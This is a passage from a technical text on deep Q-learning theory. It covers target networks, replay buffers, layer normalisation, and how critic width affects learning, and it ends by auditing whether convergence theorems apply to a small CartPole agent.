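Wang's theorem shows that an infinite set of features is compatible with a high discount factor and many actions. But it doesn't cover training the hidden layers, changing the behaviour policy, or using the ordinary semi-gradient update. The one-state examples that diverge under uniform exploration use that update, so the theorem doesn't contradict them.

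## Target networks, replay and normalisation

Most of the Q-learning theorems so far describe one network that computes its own targets and learns from transitions in the order they arrive. The deep Q-network (DQN), a standard agent for tasks with a small set of actions, instead computes targets with an older copy of the network, called the target network. It also trains on random samples from a buffer of past transitions. Some newer agents also normalise the activations in their hidden layers. Each addition changes the dynamics, so a theorem about the plain update may not apply to these agents.

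### A series of regressions

Suppose the agent refreshes its target network only after the main network has fitted the current targets as well as it can. Each round is then a regression on fixed labels. This idealised procedure is fitted Q-iteration:

$$Q_{k+1}=\arg\min_{f\in\mathcal F}\ \mathbb E_{(s,a)\sim\sigma}\Bigl[\bigl(f(s,a)-(\mathcal TQ_k)(s,a)\bigr)^2\Bigr],$$

where $\mathcal T$ is the Bellman operator with a maximum in the target and $\sigma$ is the distribution of the data.

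In the infinite-width equation, freezing the target removes the feedback that causes divergence and leaves regression with a positive definite kernel, which converges. Each round therefore replaces $Q_k$ with $\mathcal TQ_k$ at every state-action pair, which multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$. The argument works for every $\gamma$ below 1, any number of actions and any fixed behaviour policy that visits every pair. It doesn't need the greedy-action condition, and it covers the one-state examples that diverged under uniform exploration.

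Width is essential here, because the network must be able to fit all the targets at once. In the two-state example with a single weight $w$ and $\gamma=0.9$, exact regression multiplies $w$ in each round by

$$\frac{3.6-1.8p}{4-3p},$$

where $p$ is the share of data from state 1. This factor exceeds 1 when $p$ is above one third, exactly the threshold for plain TD. However rarely the agent refreshes the target, $w$ still diverges.

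The width that makes the network stable also makes it slow to train. If $K(x,x)=1$ and the task has 1,000 state-action pairs, the slowest component of the regression error takes at least 1,000 units of training time to shrink by a factor of $e$. At width 10,000 and $\eta=1$, that is at least 10 million updates, which complete only part of a single round.

### How regression errors build up

Fan, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Deep Q-Learning*, worked out what happens when each regression leaves some error. Let $e_k=Q_k-\mathcal TQ_{k-1}$ be the error of round $k$. Since $\mathcal TQ^*=Q^*$, the distance to the optimal Q-function is

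$$Q_k-Q^*=e_k+(\mathcal TQ_{k-1}-\mathcal TQ^*).$$

The second part is at most $\gamma$ times the expected distance $|Q_{k-1}-Q^*|$ at the next state, for some choice of actions. Applying this bound repeatedly shows that an error made $j$ rounds ago contributes with weight $\gamma^j$, but at the states an agent could reach $j$ steps later. The regression controls its errors only on average over $\sigma$, so if some policy leads to states that are rare in the data, the error there can be much larger than the average.

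Fan and colleagues therefore need a coverage assumption. Start from a distribution $\mu$ over states and actions, follow any sequence of policies for $j$ steps, and call the resulting distribution $\nu$. The coefficient $\kappa(j)$ is the largest possible value of $\sqrt{\mathbb E_\sigma[(\nu/\sigma)^2]}$. With $n$ pairs and uniform data, it reaches $\sqrt n$ if a policy can steer the agent to a single pair. A weighted average of these coefficients must be at most some finite $\phi$, which is never below 1. The loss of the final greedy policy $\pi_K$ then satisfies

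$$\lVert Q^*-Q^{\pi_K}\rVert_{1,\mu}\le\frac{2\phi\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\max_k\lVert e_k\rVert_\sigma+\frac{4\gamma^{K+1}}{(1-\gamma)^2}R_{\max},$$

where $R_{\max}$ bounds the rewards.

At $\gamma=0.99$ with perfect coverage ($\phi=1$), the first factor is 19,800. Values can be as large as 100, but to guarantee a loss of at most 1 from this term, every regression must have a typical error below 0.00005. The second term falls below 1 after about 1,050 rounds.

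Fan and colleagues also bound the regression errors for sparse ReLU networks, in which most weights are zero. They assume that every Bellman target of such a network is a smooth function, or a composition of smooth functions. If the targets have smoothness $\beta$ in $r$ state variables, the policy's loss falls as $n^{-\beta/(2\beta+r)}$ with $n$ samples per round, up to constants and logarithms. With $\beta=2$ and $r=4$, 10,000 samples bring this rate to 0.1, using a network with only about 100 nonzero weights. (The factor $\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2$ is 90 at $\gamma=0.9$, and offsetting it takes 66 million times as many samples.)

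These networks are tiny compared with the ones in the finite-width theorems, but Fan and colleagues assume that each regression reaches its global optimum. They suggest that theorems about supervised learning with very wide networks could justify this assumption. That would take more work, because their bound on the sampling error relies on sparse networks, and networks in the kernel regime are dense. *On the Global Convergence of Fitted Q-Iteration with Two-layer Neural Network Parametrization* (2022) avoids the assumption by rewriting each regression for a one-hidden-layer ReLU network as a convex problem with the same minimum, so its algorithm differs from the gradient descent that deep agents use.

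The analysis also replaces the replay buffer with fresh, independent samples from a fixed $\sigma$, so it doesn't cover a behaviour policy that changes during training.

### Naming the sources of error

Kolomeytsev (2026), in *A Convergence Framework for Deep V-Learning*, split the error of a round into parts that a practical agent would have to control. The paper, from September 2026, concerns agents that learn a state-value function $V$ and choose actions with a predictive model of the environment. The bound adds up six errors:

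- the regression's failure to fit its targets
- the reuse of stored outcomes in place of fresh ones
- targets that come from an outdated network or from the predictive model
- the difference between the policies in the replay buffer and the current one
- mistakes in choosing actions, due to an inaccurate model or a network that has changed since the last refresh
- random exploration

Exploration matters because $V$ doesn't take the action as an input. Suppose two actions are worth 1 and 0, and the agent is ε-greedy with $\varepsilon=0.1$. It takes the better action 95% of the time, so its average target is 0.95, whereas the Bellman operator gives 1. More data can't remove this gap. A Q-network doesn't have this problem because it fits a separate value for each action.

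Tasks in this framework last at most $H$ steps. Each transition uses one step, so an error can't propagate beyond $H$ steps, and only the last $H-1$ rounds contribute to the final loss. The drawback is a factor that grows quickly with $H$. Under the mean-square version of the coverage assumption, this factor is at least of order $H^{5/2}$ as $\gamma$ approaches 1 if one data distribution has to cover all the time steps.

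Kolomeytsev proves that the expected loss goes to zero for an idealised agent. This agent can restart a simulator in randomly drawn states, uses each outcome once, nearly minimises every regression loss and has access to the exact expected value of each action. For an agent with a first-in, first-out replay buffer and stochastic gradient descent, the theorem shows that the loss goes to zero if all six errors do, but it has not yet been proved that they do.

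### How long to freeze the target

Deep agents refresh their target network long before the regression has converged. In the two-state example that diverges at infinite width, with kernel entries 1, 1.9 and 4, $\gamma=0.9$ and 90% of the updates from state 1, the errors grow if the agent refreshes the target more often than about every 14.8 units of training time, and shrink if it refreshes less often. At width 10,000, 14.8 units is 148,000 updates. If the agent refreshes every 100 units, each round eventually reduces the error by about 10%, close to the reduction that exact regression would give.

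The relevant quantity is the training time between refreshes, which is the number of updates multiplied by the step size. If an agent keeps that number fixed while its step size shrinks to zero, the training time between refreshes also shrinks to zero, so the agent ends up behaving like plain TD. In *Why Target Networks Stabilise Temporal Difference Methods*, Fellows, Smith and Whiteson (2023) prove the corresponding result for general smooth models, showing that with shrinking step sizes, stability depends only on the derivative of the average TD update and not on the refresh period.

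With a fixed step size $\alpha$, the period does matter. Fellows and colleagues assume that a full regression round would be a contraction with some factor $a<1$, and that the curvature of the regression loss is at least $\lambda>0$ in every direction. If $b$ bounds how much one plain TD update can stretch the distance to the solution, and $\alpha$ is small enough, then training is stable when the number of updates between refreshes satisfies

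$$k>1+\frac{\log\bigl((1-a)/(a+b)\bigr)}{\log(1-\alpha\lambda)}.$$

The weights converge to a small region around the solution, whose size depends on the step size and the noise. With $a=0.85$, $b=1.5$ and $\alpha=0.1$, the formula requires 28 updates if $\lambda=1$ and about 2,750 if $\lambda=0.01$.

This doesn't transfer directly to wide networks, because in the kernel regime a network with more weights than state-action pairs has directions in weight space that don't affect any value, so $\lambda=0$. For a linear model, $a<1$ also implies that plain TD would converge with a small enough step size, because the average update then always points partly towards the solution under a suitable measure of distance. The theorem therefore better explains how a target network permits larger steps than how it produces convergence where plain TD fails at every step size.

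Fellows and colleagues claim too much when they argue that a regularisation term can enforce their conditions for any task, data distribution and model. The term leaves the TD update itself unchanged, so in the one-weight example with $p$ above one third, the first step after each refresh still moves $w$ away from zero. Later steps don't bring it back for any step size the theorem allows.

The experiment on Baird's star is more encouraging. With a step size of 0.01 and $\gamma=0.99$, the weights diverged when the target changed every 1, 5 or 10 updates, and converged when it changed every 500 or more. The features in this experiment can represent every target, as a very wide network can.

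### What replay does to the data

A replay buffer can hold a million transitions, so two random draws from it are rarely close in time. This makes the samples in a training batch much closer to independent than consecutive transitions are. It also reduces the noise in the updates, and Fan and colleagues use replay to justify their independence assumption.

At infinite width, the correlation between successive transitions averages out even without replay. Replay still changes the distribution $\mu$ in the limit equation, which becomes an average over the policies that filled the buffer. The training data therefore change gradually, even when the agent's policy switches abruptly near a tie between two actions.

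Averaging over old policies also makes the data more off-policy, which can undo the stabilising effect of on-policy exploration. In the earlier example with a single state, two zero-reward actions, $\gamma=0.95$ and the kernel above, the buffer might mix uniformly random data from an early exploration phase with the agent's current ε-greedy data ($\varepsilon=0.1$). If more than about 62% of the transitions come from the early phase, the values can keep growing until newer data replace those transitions.

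The earlier analysis of deep Q-networks with ε-greedy exploration doesn't cover this mixing, because it assumes that all samples come from the current policy. There seems to be no wide-network theorem for a buffer that a changing policy fills over time.

### Normalising the hidden layer

Gallici, Fellows and colleagues (2024), in *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning*, asked whether normalisation could replace both the target network and the buffer. They studied layer normalisation (LayerNorm), which subtracts the average activation of the hidden layer and then rescales the result. In their version the normalised vector has length at most 1, whatever the input or the size of the weights. The network is

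$$Q(x)=w^\top\sigma_2\bigl(\mathrm{LayerNorm}(\sigma_1(Mx))\bigr),$$

with hidden weights $M$, output weights $w$ and smooth nonlinearities $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$. The width is $m$ (the paper writes $k$).

Let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of the average TD update with respect to the weights. If $v^\top Jv<0$ for every nonzero vector $v$, the average update always points partly towards the solution. Gallici and colleagues prove that TD then converges in mean square, provided the step sizes shrink suitably, the weights stay in a bounded set and the sampling distribution is fixed. To check the condition, they split it into two parts:

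$$v^\top Jv=\mathbb E\bigl[\gamma g(x')g(x)-g(x)^2\bigr]+\mathbb E\bigl[\delta\,v^\top\nabla^2Q(x)\,v\bigr],\qquad g(x)=v^\top\nabla Q(x).$$

The second part comes from the network's curvature and can be positive even with on-policy data. It vanishes as $1/\sqrt m$ because a wide network is almost linear in its weights. In the first part, the contribution of the hidden weights vanishes as $1/m$, which leaves the output weights. Their gradient is the vector of normalised features after $\sigma_2$, and its length is at most $L$, the steepest slope of $\sigma_2$. Completing the square gives

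$$\gamma g(x')g(x)-g(x)^2\le\tfrac14\gamma^2g(x')^2\le\Bigl(\frac{\gamma L}{2}\Bigr)^2\lVert v_w\rVert^2,$$

where $v_w$ is the part of $v$ that belongs to the output weights.

This bound holds for every pair of inputs, so it doesn't depend on which policy collected the data. But the bound is positive, so normalisation alone doesn't guarantee stability. Gallici and colleagues therefore add weight decay slightly stronger than $(\gamma L/2)^2$ to the output weights, and some decay to the hidden weights. Their theorem states that the stability condition then holds above some finite width, but it gives no formula for that width.

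The large width removes the curvature and the influence of the hidden layer, leaving something close to a linear model with bounded features and weight decay. Gallici and colleagues contrast their finite-width analysis with earlier work on the tangent kernel, which they consider unrealistic because real networks are never infinitely wide. Their theorem avoids the infinite-width limit but still relies on the network being nearly linear.

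The required weight decay distorts the values badly. Take one state that returns to itself with a reward of 1, and let $L=1$ and $\gamma=0.99$. The decay must be above 0.245, and the normalised features have length close to 1, so the estimate settles at about

$$\frac{1}{0.01+0.245}\approx3.9,$$

while the true value is 100. Gallici and colleagues acknowledge that strong decay pulls the solution towards zero, and recommend it only where LayerNorm alone fails.

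Many tasks need much less decay than the theorem specifies. The earlier eleven-state star has a kernel whose diagonal entries all equal 1, which normalised features can produce, and it still diverges at $\gamma=0.9$. A decay of about 0.052 on the output weights, a quarter of the amount the theorem specifies, stops the growth. On Baird's star, Gallici and colleagues likewise found that LayerNorm provided most of the stabilising effect and that a small decay was enough.

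### An agent without a target network or a large buffer

Gallici and colleagues built an agent called PQN (parallelised Q-network) on this idea. It runs many copies of the environment at once, acts ε-greedily in all of them, and trains on the newest transitions. These transitions come from the current policy, so they are closer to on-policy than samples from a large replay buffer.

| Benchmark | Result for PQN |
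|---|---|
| Atari, 10 games | higher final score than PPO, a widely used policy-based method, in 1 hour of training instead of 2.5 |
| Atari, 57 games | human-level scores in 40 games; the median score of Rainbow, an elaborate DQN variant, with about 50 times less computing time but more frames |
| Craftax, an open-ended survival game | 16.0% of the maximum score with a recurrent network, compared with 15.3% for PPO |
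| Hanabi, a cooperative card game | about 24 points on average, with far fewer samples than a multi-agent version of PPO |

PQN did worst on Atari games that need extensive exploration. Removing LayerNorm significantly lowered its Atari scores. Adding a standard replay buffer of a million transitions didn't change final performance but made training about six times slower. Replay therefore isn't always necessary when many parallel environments supply varied data.

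These results are good evidence for the design, but they don't test the theorem. Apart from Baird's star, every experiment used LayerNorm without weight decay, where the theorem gives no guarantee. The theorem also requires smooth units, but the Atari network applies ReLU after each normalisation, according to *Hadamax Encoding* (2025), a follow-up built on PQN.

### Multi-step targets and Adam

PQN's targets look several steps ahead. The λ-return $R_t$ is a blend of the rewards that actually followed and the network's own estimates:

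$$R_t=r_t+\gamma\Bigl[\lambda R_{t+1}+(1-\lambda)\max_bQ(s_{t+1},b)\Bigr].$$

At $\lambda=0$ this is the ordinary Q-learning target. On Atari, $\lambda=0.65$ clearly outperformed $\lambda=0$, so the one-step update in the wide-network theorems poorly describes the agent that achieved these scores.

Targets that span more steps help stability because the network's own estimates count for less in them. In the one-weight example with data only from state 1, an $n$-step target changes $w$ in proportion to $(2\gamma^n-1)w$. At $\gamma=0.9$, the weight grows for $n$ up to 6 and shrinks from $n=7$ on.

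In Q-learning, however, λ-returns include rewards from later exploratory actions, which can lower the estimated values. For example, if a single state has two actions with rewards of 1 and 0, and $\gamma=0.9$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the better action has a value of 10, but its estimate with $\lambda=0.65$ settles at about 9.7. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's linear theorem covers λ-returns for a fixed policy with on-policy data, so it should be possible to extend that result to the kernel regime. There seems to be no wide-network theorem for Q-learning with λ-returns.

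The same is true of Adam, which many deep agents use instead of plain gradient steps. Adam divides a running average of each weight's gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient, so multiplying all the TD errors by ten leaves the update almost unchanged. In the infinite-width equation, the values would change ten times as fast. The division also gives each weight its own step size, so the tangent kernel no longer determines how an update at one input affects the value at another.

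Adam can make divergence harder to notice without preventing it. In the one-weight example with data only from state 1, plain TD makes $w$ grow exponentially. Adam with a step size of 0.001 adds only about 0.1 to $w$ over 100 updates, but $w$ keeps growing at that rate throughout training.

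## What happens when Q-networks are made wider

A wider network follows the infinite-width equation more closely if its scaling keeps it in the kernel regime. Where that equation converges, extra width should make learning more accurate and no less stable. Experiments on working agents only sometimes show this. Some critics keep improving up to a width of 4,096, while others get worse as they grow or stop learning.

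### Wider critics that need less data

Fu, Rybkin and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL*, trained critics of width 256 to 4,096 on simulated robot tasks. Every critic used normalisation and had two residual blocks, which are groups of layers that add their output to their input. On four of the tasks, Fu and colleagues varied the width, the batch size and the number of updates per new transition, with at least five training runs per setting.

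Wider critics generally reached a given score with less data. For a task in which a humanoid robot crawls, with one update per transition, their fitted formulas give these values:

| Weights in the network | Transitions needed | Best batch size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 810,000 | 135 |
| 10 million | 459,000 | 900 |
| 100 million | 396,000 | 1,580 |

The first tenfold increase in size saves 43% of the data, and the second saves 14%. If the formula holds beyond the sizes tested, even an infinitely large network would need about 380,000 transitions.

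The best batch size grows with width because narrow critics generalize poorly when trained with large batches. At widths of 256 and 512, larger batches reduced the TD error on the training data, but the error on held-out transitions stopped falling or rose. Fu and colleagues call this TD-overfitting. Wider critics had lower errors on both sets of data, unlike in ordinary overfitting, where a larger model fits the training data better and new data worse.

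Their explanation is that a narrow network must share features between many state-action pairs, so fitting the target at one pair disturbs the values at others. Those values then become targets. A large batch makes each update less noisy, which pushes the network more directly towards these poor targets.

To test this, they trained a second critic to fit the main critic's targets without contributing to them. When the main critic had width 512, even a second critic of width 2,048 did only slightly better on held-out data than a smaller one. But a second critic of width 512 could fit the targets from a main critic of width 2,048 quite well. The quality of the targets therefore mattered more than the capacity of the network fitting them.

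These results are better evidence about the speed of learning than about its stability, because Fu and colleagues replaced each learning curve with the closest curve that never falls. They counted how much data an agent needed to reach a given score, even if its performance later dropped. One of their two agent designs resets all its weights every 2.5 million gradient steps, and they removed the temporary drops in performance that follow. Greater width also didn't help everywhere. On a task in which a humanoid has to stand up, width 2,048 did worse than 1,024 when the agent made few updates per transition.

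Sanokowski, Sarmadi and Khadiv (2026) show in *FERPO* how badly a critic can do when it is too narrow. They trained a simulated humanoid robot to walk on flat ground with two on-policy methods, FERPO and REPPO, and changed the critic's width but kept its depth and the actor's width fixed.

| Critic width | Final return, FERPO | Final return, REPPO |
|---|---|---|
| 62 | 6.3 | 4.2 |
| 124 | 23.0 | 22.1 |

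Each entry averages only two training runs, but the drop is large for both methods. In a separate five-run experiment on the same task, FERPO with a critic of width 1,024 reached 34.0. Doubling the width from 62 therefore added about 17 points, and a further eightfold increase added 11.

REPPO improves its policy by differentiating the critic with respect to the action, while FERPO uses only the critic's values. Since both methods failed at width 62, inaccurate derivatives can't be the only cause. The simplest explanation is that the critic was too small to represent the required values, but Sanokowski and colleagues caution that they can't identify the source of the error from their results.

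### Larger networks that learn less

Creus Castanyer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) found the opposite on Atari games in *Stable Gradients for Stable Learning at Scale in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They increased the depth and width of the fully connected layers that follow the image-processing layers. They tested networks with 2.4 million to 80 million weights and did three training runs per setting.

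The scores of DQN and Rainbow fell consistently as the networks grew. PQN scored well only with shallow networks. In deeper ones, the gradients shrank almost to zero and the scores collapsed, even though PQN normalises its hidden layers.

Creus Castanyer and colleagues reproduced the problem without reinforcement learning. Networks of every size learned to classify a standard set of small images. When the researchers periodically reshuffled the labels, shallow networks partly recovered after each change and deep ones did not. Changing targets are therefore enough to cause the failure, even without bootstrapping or exploration.

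Their remedy has two parts. The first feeds the output of the image-processing layers directly into every later block, which gives gradients a short path back. In their largest network, giving five blocks this connection instead of one raised the average score from 0.25 to 0.58 of human level. The second is an optimiser called Kron, which accounts for how changes to different weights interact. With both parts, PQN improved in 90% of 57 Atari games, by a median of 83%.

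In *Module-Specific Training Strategies for Effective Network Scaling in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2025) enlarged one part of an agent at a time. The agent, MR.Q, has an actor, a critic, and an encoder that turns observations into features. Ma and colleagues made the critic up to five times as wide and five times as deep, which increased its size from about 3 million to 139 million weights. They tested it on two difficult simulated-robot tasks, with eight training runs per setting.

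Ordinary critics got much worse with size in most of the architectures, and those without residual connections collapsed. The encoder, which learns to predict rewards and next states instead of bootstrapped values, kept scaling well at the largest size when it had normalisation and residual connections. Since both parts belong to the same agent, this difference suggests that the critic's training targets are a large part of the problem.

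Ma and colleagues got better results from large critics by removing 60% of the connections and periodically replacing weak connections with new ones. This worked best in networks that also had residual connections.

### Freezing most of a large critic

A large critic can also do better if training changes less of it. In *Low-Rank Adaptation for Critic Learning in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, Zhuang, Bian and colleagues (2026) froze the random initial weight matrices of the residual blocks and trained a low-rank correction to each. A correction of rank $r$ is the product of a matrix with $r$ columns and a matrix with $r$ rows. At rank 96, the correction to a 1,024-by-1,024 matrix has 19% as many trainable weights as the full matrix.

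The experiments covered three combinations of agent and critic architecture and 13 robot tasks in total, with five training runs per setting. The low-rank critics had the highest average return in all three combinations. Random pruning to a similar number of trainable weights also beat ordinary training, but usually by less.

A small experiment in the same paper compares regression with bootstrapping. The task is a chain of 15 states with $\gamma=0.97$, and the critic has two hidden layers of width 256. The data are 500 transitions from a random policy, but the policy under evaluation always moves right. When Zhuang and colleagues trained the critic directly on the true values, full training gave the lowest error. With off-policy TD, low-rank corrections did better than full training, and rank 1 did best. The rank-1 critic has about 1,100 trainable weights, compared with 82,000 for the full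 critic.

This fits the earlier result that a kernel can be good enough for regression and still fail at TD, but it doesn't show that the critics were too wide. Zhuang and colleagues compared low-rank critics of two sizes on robot tasks, and the larger one, which was both wider and deeper, had higher returns.

The proposed explanation for the gains is reduced overfitting. On one task, the low-rank critic had both the highest return and the lowest TD error on held-out data, which fits that explanation. On another, it had the highest return but not the lowest held-out error, so reduced overfitting can't fully explain the gains.

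The features change considerably, even though the frozen random weights may suggest the kernel regime. In one of the architectures, every unit's weight vector must have length 1, and its frozen part has length 0.71. The correction added to the frozen part therefore has a length of at least 0.29, and if the two are perpendicular, they are equally long. In a very wide network in the kernel regime, the correction would be tiny compared with the frozen part.

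### Why these results can coexist

Fu and colleagues made critics wider but not deeper, used regularised architectures and looked for a good batch size at each width. For 13 further tasks they relied on older experiments with a fixed batch size of 128, in which some larger networks did worse. An experimenter who changes only the width may therefore be measuring how badly the other settings suit the new network.

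Most of the failures involved deeper networks, where the gradient has to pass through more layers. But agents built on Simba, another architecture with normalisation and residual connections, also got worse when Ma and colleagues widened them without making them deeper.

None of these experiments approaches the kernel limit, because the step size doesn't shrink with width as that limit requires. With standard initialisation, a unit that receives inputs of size about 1 from $m$ units in the layer below starts with weights of size about $1/\sqrt m$, so its total input is of order one. Adam changes each weight by roughly the step size $\eta$ at each update, whatever the width. If all these changes push the total input in the same direction, one update shifts it by $\eta m$.

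The table uses $\eta=0.0003$, the step size in the experiments of Fu and colleagues.

| Width | Shift over all of training in the kernel regime, ignoring constants | Largest shift from one Adam update |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| 1,024 | 0.03 | 0.3 |
| 4,096 | 0.016 | 1.2 |

Real updates average over many transitions, so the changes rarely align exactly, and normalisation limits their effect. But at a fixed step size, a wider network's features can still move further, whereas in the kernel regime they must move less as width grows.

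The step size $\eta$ must shrink as $1/m$ to keep the shift per update the same at every width. The maximal update parameterisation sets Adam's step size in hidden layers this way, and this scaling leads to a limit in which features change. To reach the kernel limit instead, $\eta$ must shrink as $m^{-3/2}$. When the width grows from 256 to 4,096, the first rule divides the step size by 16 and the second divides it by 64.

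In practice, the best step size falls more slowly. With the batch size held fixed, the formulas fitted by Fu and colleagues imply that it falls by a factor of about 4 to 6 over the same range, depending on the task. Wider critics work best with larger batches, which allow larger steps, and this partly offsets the reduction. This helps explain why keeping the step size at 0.0003 increased the data they needed by at most a few per cent.

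Reducing the step size uniformly doesn't fix the failures, though. Creus Castanyer and colleagues tried dividing and multiplying it by 10, and neither change worked as well as their remedy. The limits require particular scalings for each layer, which a single factor for the whole network doesn't provide.

### Loss of plasticity and collapse of feature rank

The failing networks often don't diverge. Instead, they lose plasticity, the ability to fit new targets. Researchers look for this with two measurements.

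One measure is the share of dormant units, whose output is close to zero for every input in a batch. If a ReLU unit outputs exactly zero for all the data, its input and output weights get no gradient, so it can't recover through its own updates until the data or the layers below it change.

The other is the effective rank of the features in the last hidden layer, which is the number of directions in which they vary appreciably. A common version counts how many of the feature matrix's largest singular values are needed to make up at least 99% of the sum of all its singular values. If the singular values are 10, 5, 0.1 and 0.02, the first two make up 99.2% of the sum, so the effective rank is 2, even though the features span four directions.

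In the PQN experiments of Creus Castanyer and colleagues, deeper networks had more dormant units and a lower effective rank. Ma and colleagues found many dormant units in their ordinary 139-million-weight critics, and replacing connections during training reduced the number. But critics without residual connections could lose most of their rank even when few units were dormant, so keeping units active is not enough to keep the features varied.

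A low feature rank can undo the benefit of width. Suppose the features of all states have collapsed onto a single direction, and state 2's features are twice state 1's. The network then gives state 2 twice the value of state 1, whatever the output weights are. This is the one-weight model from the earlier two-state example, which diverges at $\gamma=0.9$ when more than a third of the updates come from state 1. Having 4,096 units in the last layer makes no difference unless the lower layers separate the features again.

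A model with fixed features can't reproduce any of these effects. In the kernel regime, each unit stays close to its initial state, so hardly any units become dormant and the rank of the features doesn't collapse. The kernel also stays the same, so the network can always learn new targets as fast as it learned the first ones. In the image experiment with reshuffled labels, each component of the error would shrink as $e^{-\lambda t}$, with the same $\lambda$ after every reshuffle. The model therefore doesn't describe deep networks that stop recovering.

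Weight resets are further evidence. In a fixed-kernel model, a reset discards the learned values without speeding up later learning, so it could help only if those values were badly wrong. Yet Fu and colleagues report that returns typically recover quickly after a reset and often exceed their earlier level.

The model also doesn't explain TD-overfitting, in which the narrow critics got worse with larger batches. With fixed features, a fixed policy, independent samples and plain gradient steps, the expected weights after a given number of updates are the same for every batch size. A larger batch only reduces the variance around them, so it can't increase the expected squared error. TD-overfitting must therefore depend on at least one of these assumptions failing. Fixed features may not be the only one that fails, since the agents' policies also change during training.

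### Testing the kernel picture directly

There is less direct evidence on the kernel picture in value learning. *Towards Characterizing Divergence in Deep Q-Learning* (Achiam, Knight and Abbeel, 2019) measured the kernel in untrained Q-networks and found that its diagonal entries tended to grow with width. With plain gradient steps of a fixed size, the same TD error therefore changes the value more in a wider network, which is another reason to expect instability from widening a network without adjusting the step size. But because the kernel was measured before training, these results can't show whether it stays constant once training starts.

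St-Arnaud and colleagues later brought the kernel equation closer to the way deep agents train. Their version uses a target network and lets the batch of data change at set times. The kernel still stays constant in the infinite-width limit, under the same condition of a bounded training signal as in the proof by Jacot and colleagues. While the network trains on batch $X_b$ with targets $y_b$, its output follows

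$$\frac{d}{dt}f_t(x)=-K(x,X_b)\bigl(f_t(X_b)-y_b\bigr),$$

which has an explicit solution.

Even with a constant kernel, the order of the batches affects the final errors. Suppose two inputs, A and B, have a kernel of 1 on the diagonal and 0.95 between them, and the initial errors are 1 at A and $-1$ at B. Training on A until its error is zero lowers the value at B by 0.95, so B's error becomes $-1.95$. Training on B then removes that error but raises the error at A to 1.85, which is worse than at the start. If the agent trains on B first and then A, it ends with an error of $-1.85$ at B and none at A.

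An agent that forgets old values while learning new ones may therefore still follow the kernel equation. Forgetting differs from loss of plasticity, because the kernel model in this example can relearn A at the original speed. If the agent keeps alternating between the two inputs, both errors eventually shrink to zero.

St-Arnaud and colleagues tested their formulation on a deterministic grid world, where it learned efficiently and adapted as the training data changed. An agent that used the explicit solution to choose which states and actions to explore needed less data than standard deep Q-learning. These results show that the kernel equation can describe a capable learner, but they don't show whether an ordinary Q-network behaves like that learner. To test this, researchers would have to track the kernel of a finite Q-network throughout training, at several widths and with the matching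 step sizes, and compare the network's values with the equation's solution.

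## Checking whether a guarantee applies to a given agent

A convergence theorem applies to an agent only if the agent meets every one of its conditions. Seven questions reveal most mismatches.

1. What converges? It could be the value of a fixed policy, the optimal Q-function, or only the solution of a projected Bellman equation. In the last case, look for a separate bound on the distance to the true values.
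2. Does the agent use the same update? Compare the target, the optimiser, and any projection or averaging of weights.
3. Do the output scale, initial weights and step size match? Check the proof as well as the theorem. Xu and Gu state a step size proportional to $1/(mT)$ in their theorem but use $1/(m\sqrt T)$ in the proof. With $1/(mT)$ one error term would never shrink, so the proof's version must be the intended one.
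4. How large is the width error for this network, once the factors for the ball radius and the discount are included?
5. For Q-learning, do $\gamma$ and the number of actions satisfy the exploration condition?
6. Does one fixed policy collect all the data?
7. Which weights does the bound describe? Cai and colleagues bound the error of the averaged weights, and Zhang and colleagues bound the error at the best moment of training. Tian and colleagues bound the average error over training, and point out that weights from a randomly chosen update have the same expected error.

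### A small agent that balances a pole

CartPole is a standard test task in which an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. The agent observes four numbers (the cart's position and speed, and the pole's angle and angular speed) and receives a reward of 1 at every step until the pole tips too far or the cart leaves the track.

The agent to be checked is a deep Q-network with one hidden layer of 128 ReLU units, $\gamma=0.99$, and an exploration rate $\varepsilon$ that falls from 1 to 0.05. The closest reference implementation is Lightning AI's *How to train a Deep Q Network* (2025), which differs only in its final $\varepsilon$. CleanRL's *Deep Q-Learning (DQN)* and the official PyTorch example, Paszke and Towers's *Reinforcement Learning (DQN) Tutorial* (2017), match the agent's $\gamma$ and $\varepsilon$ but use deeper networks.

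| Setting | Lightning AI | CleanRL | Paszke and Towers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden units | 128 | 120, then 84 | 128, then 128 |
| $\varepsilon$ | 1 to 0.01 | 1 to 0.05 | 0.9 to 0.01 |
| Replay buffer | 1,000 transitions | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Target network | copied every 10 steps | copied every 500 steps | moves 0.5% of the way to the main network at every step |
| Optimiser and step size | Adam, 0.01 | Adam, 0.00025 | AdamW, 0.0003 |

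The audit uses Lightning AI's settings with a final $\varepsilon$ of 0.05.

### The audit

The agent aims at the optimal Q-function, so theorems about evaluating a fixed policy don't apply. The convergence theorems also assume that the state contains everything relevant to the future, but this network's inputs leave out the time. This version of CartPole stops every episode after 200 steps, and Lightning AI's code then sets the value of the next state to zero, as if the pole had fallen. The same position is therefore worth 1 just before the limit and up to 87 at the start of an episode, but the network has to give it the same value in both cases. Paszke and Towers avoid the problem by setting the next value to zero only when the agent has failed.

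The agent's update rule doesn't match the theory either. The Q-learning theorems of Sirignano and Spiliopoulos, Cai and colleagues, Xu and Gu, and Zhang and colleagues apply to updates without a target network, replay buffer or Adam. Fitted Q-iteration freezes its targets, but it completes a full regression before each refresh, while this agent makes only 10 updates between refreshes.

The scaling is also wrong for the kernel regime. PyTorch's default initialisation draws the output weights between $-0.088$ and $0.088$ at this width. Adam's first updates change each weight by about 0.01, so nine updates in the same direction can move a weight by as much as the largest possible starting value. The example run makes about 1,950 updates.

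At $m=128$, the width term is about 0.30 at the rate $m^{-1/4}$ of Cai and colleagues and 0.45 at the rate $m^{-1/6}$ of Xu and Gu, before constants. The factors for the ball radius make the first of these numbers much worse. An agent that balances indefinitely has a value of 100, so, as before, the radius $B$ must be at least about 141. The full width error is then

$$B^3m^{-1/2}+B^{5/2}m^{-1/4}\approx 250{,}000+71{,}000,$$

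which allows a typical error of about 570 in values that never exceed 100. Dividing the rewards by 100 reduces the typical error to 0.98, but the values are then at most 1.

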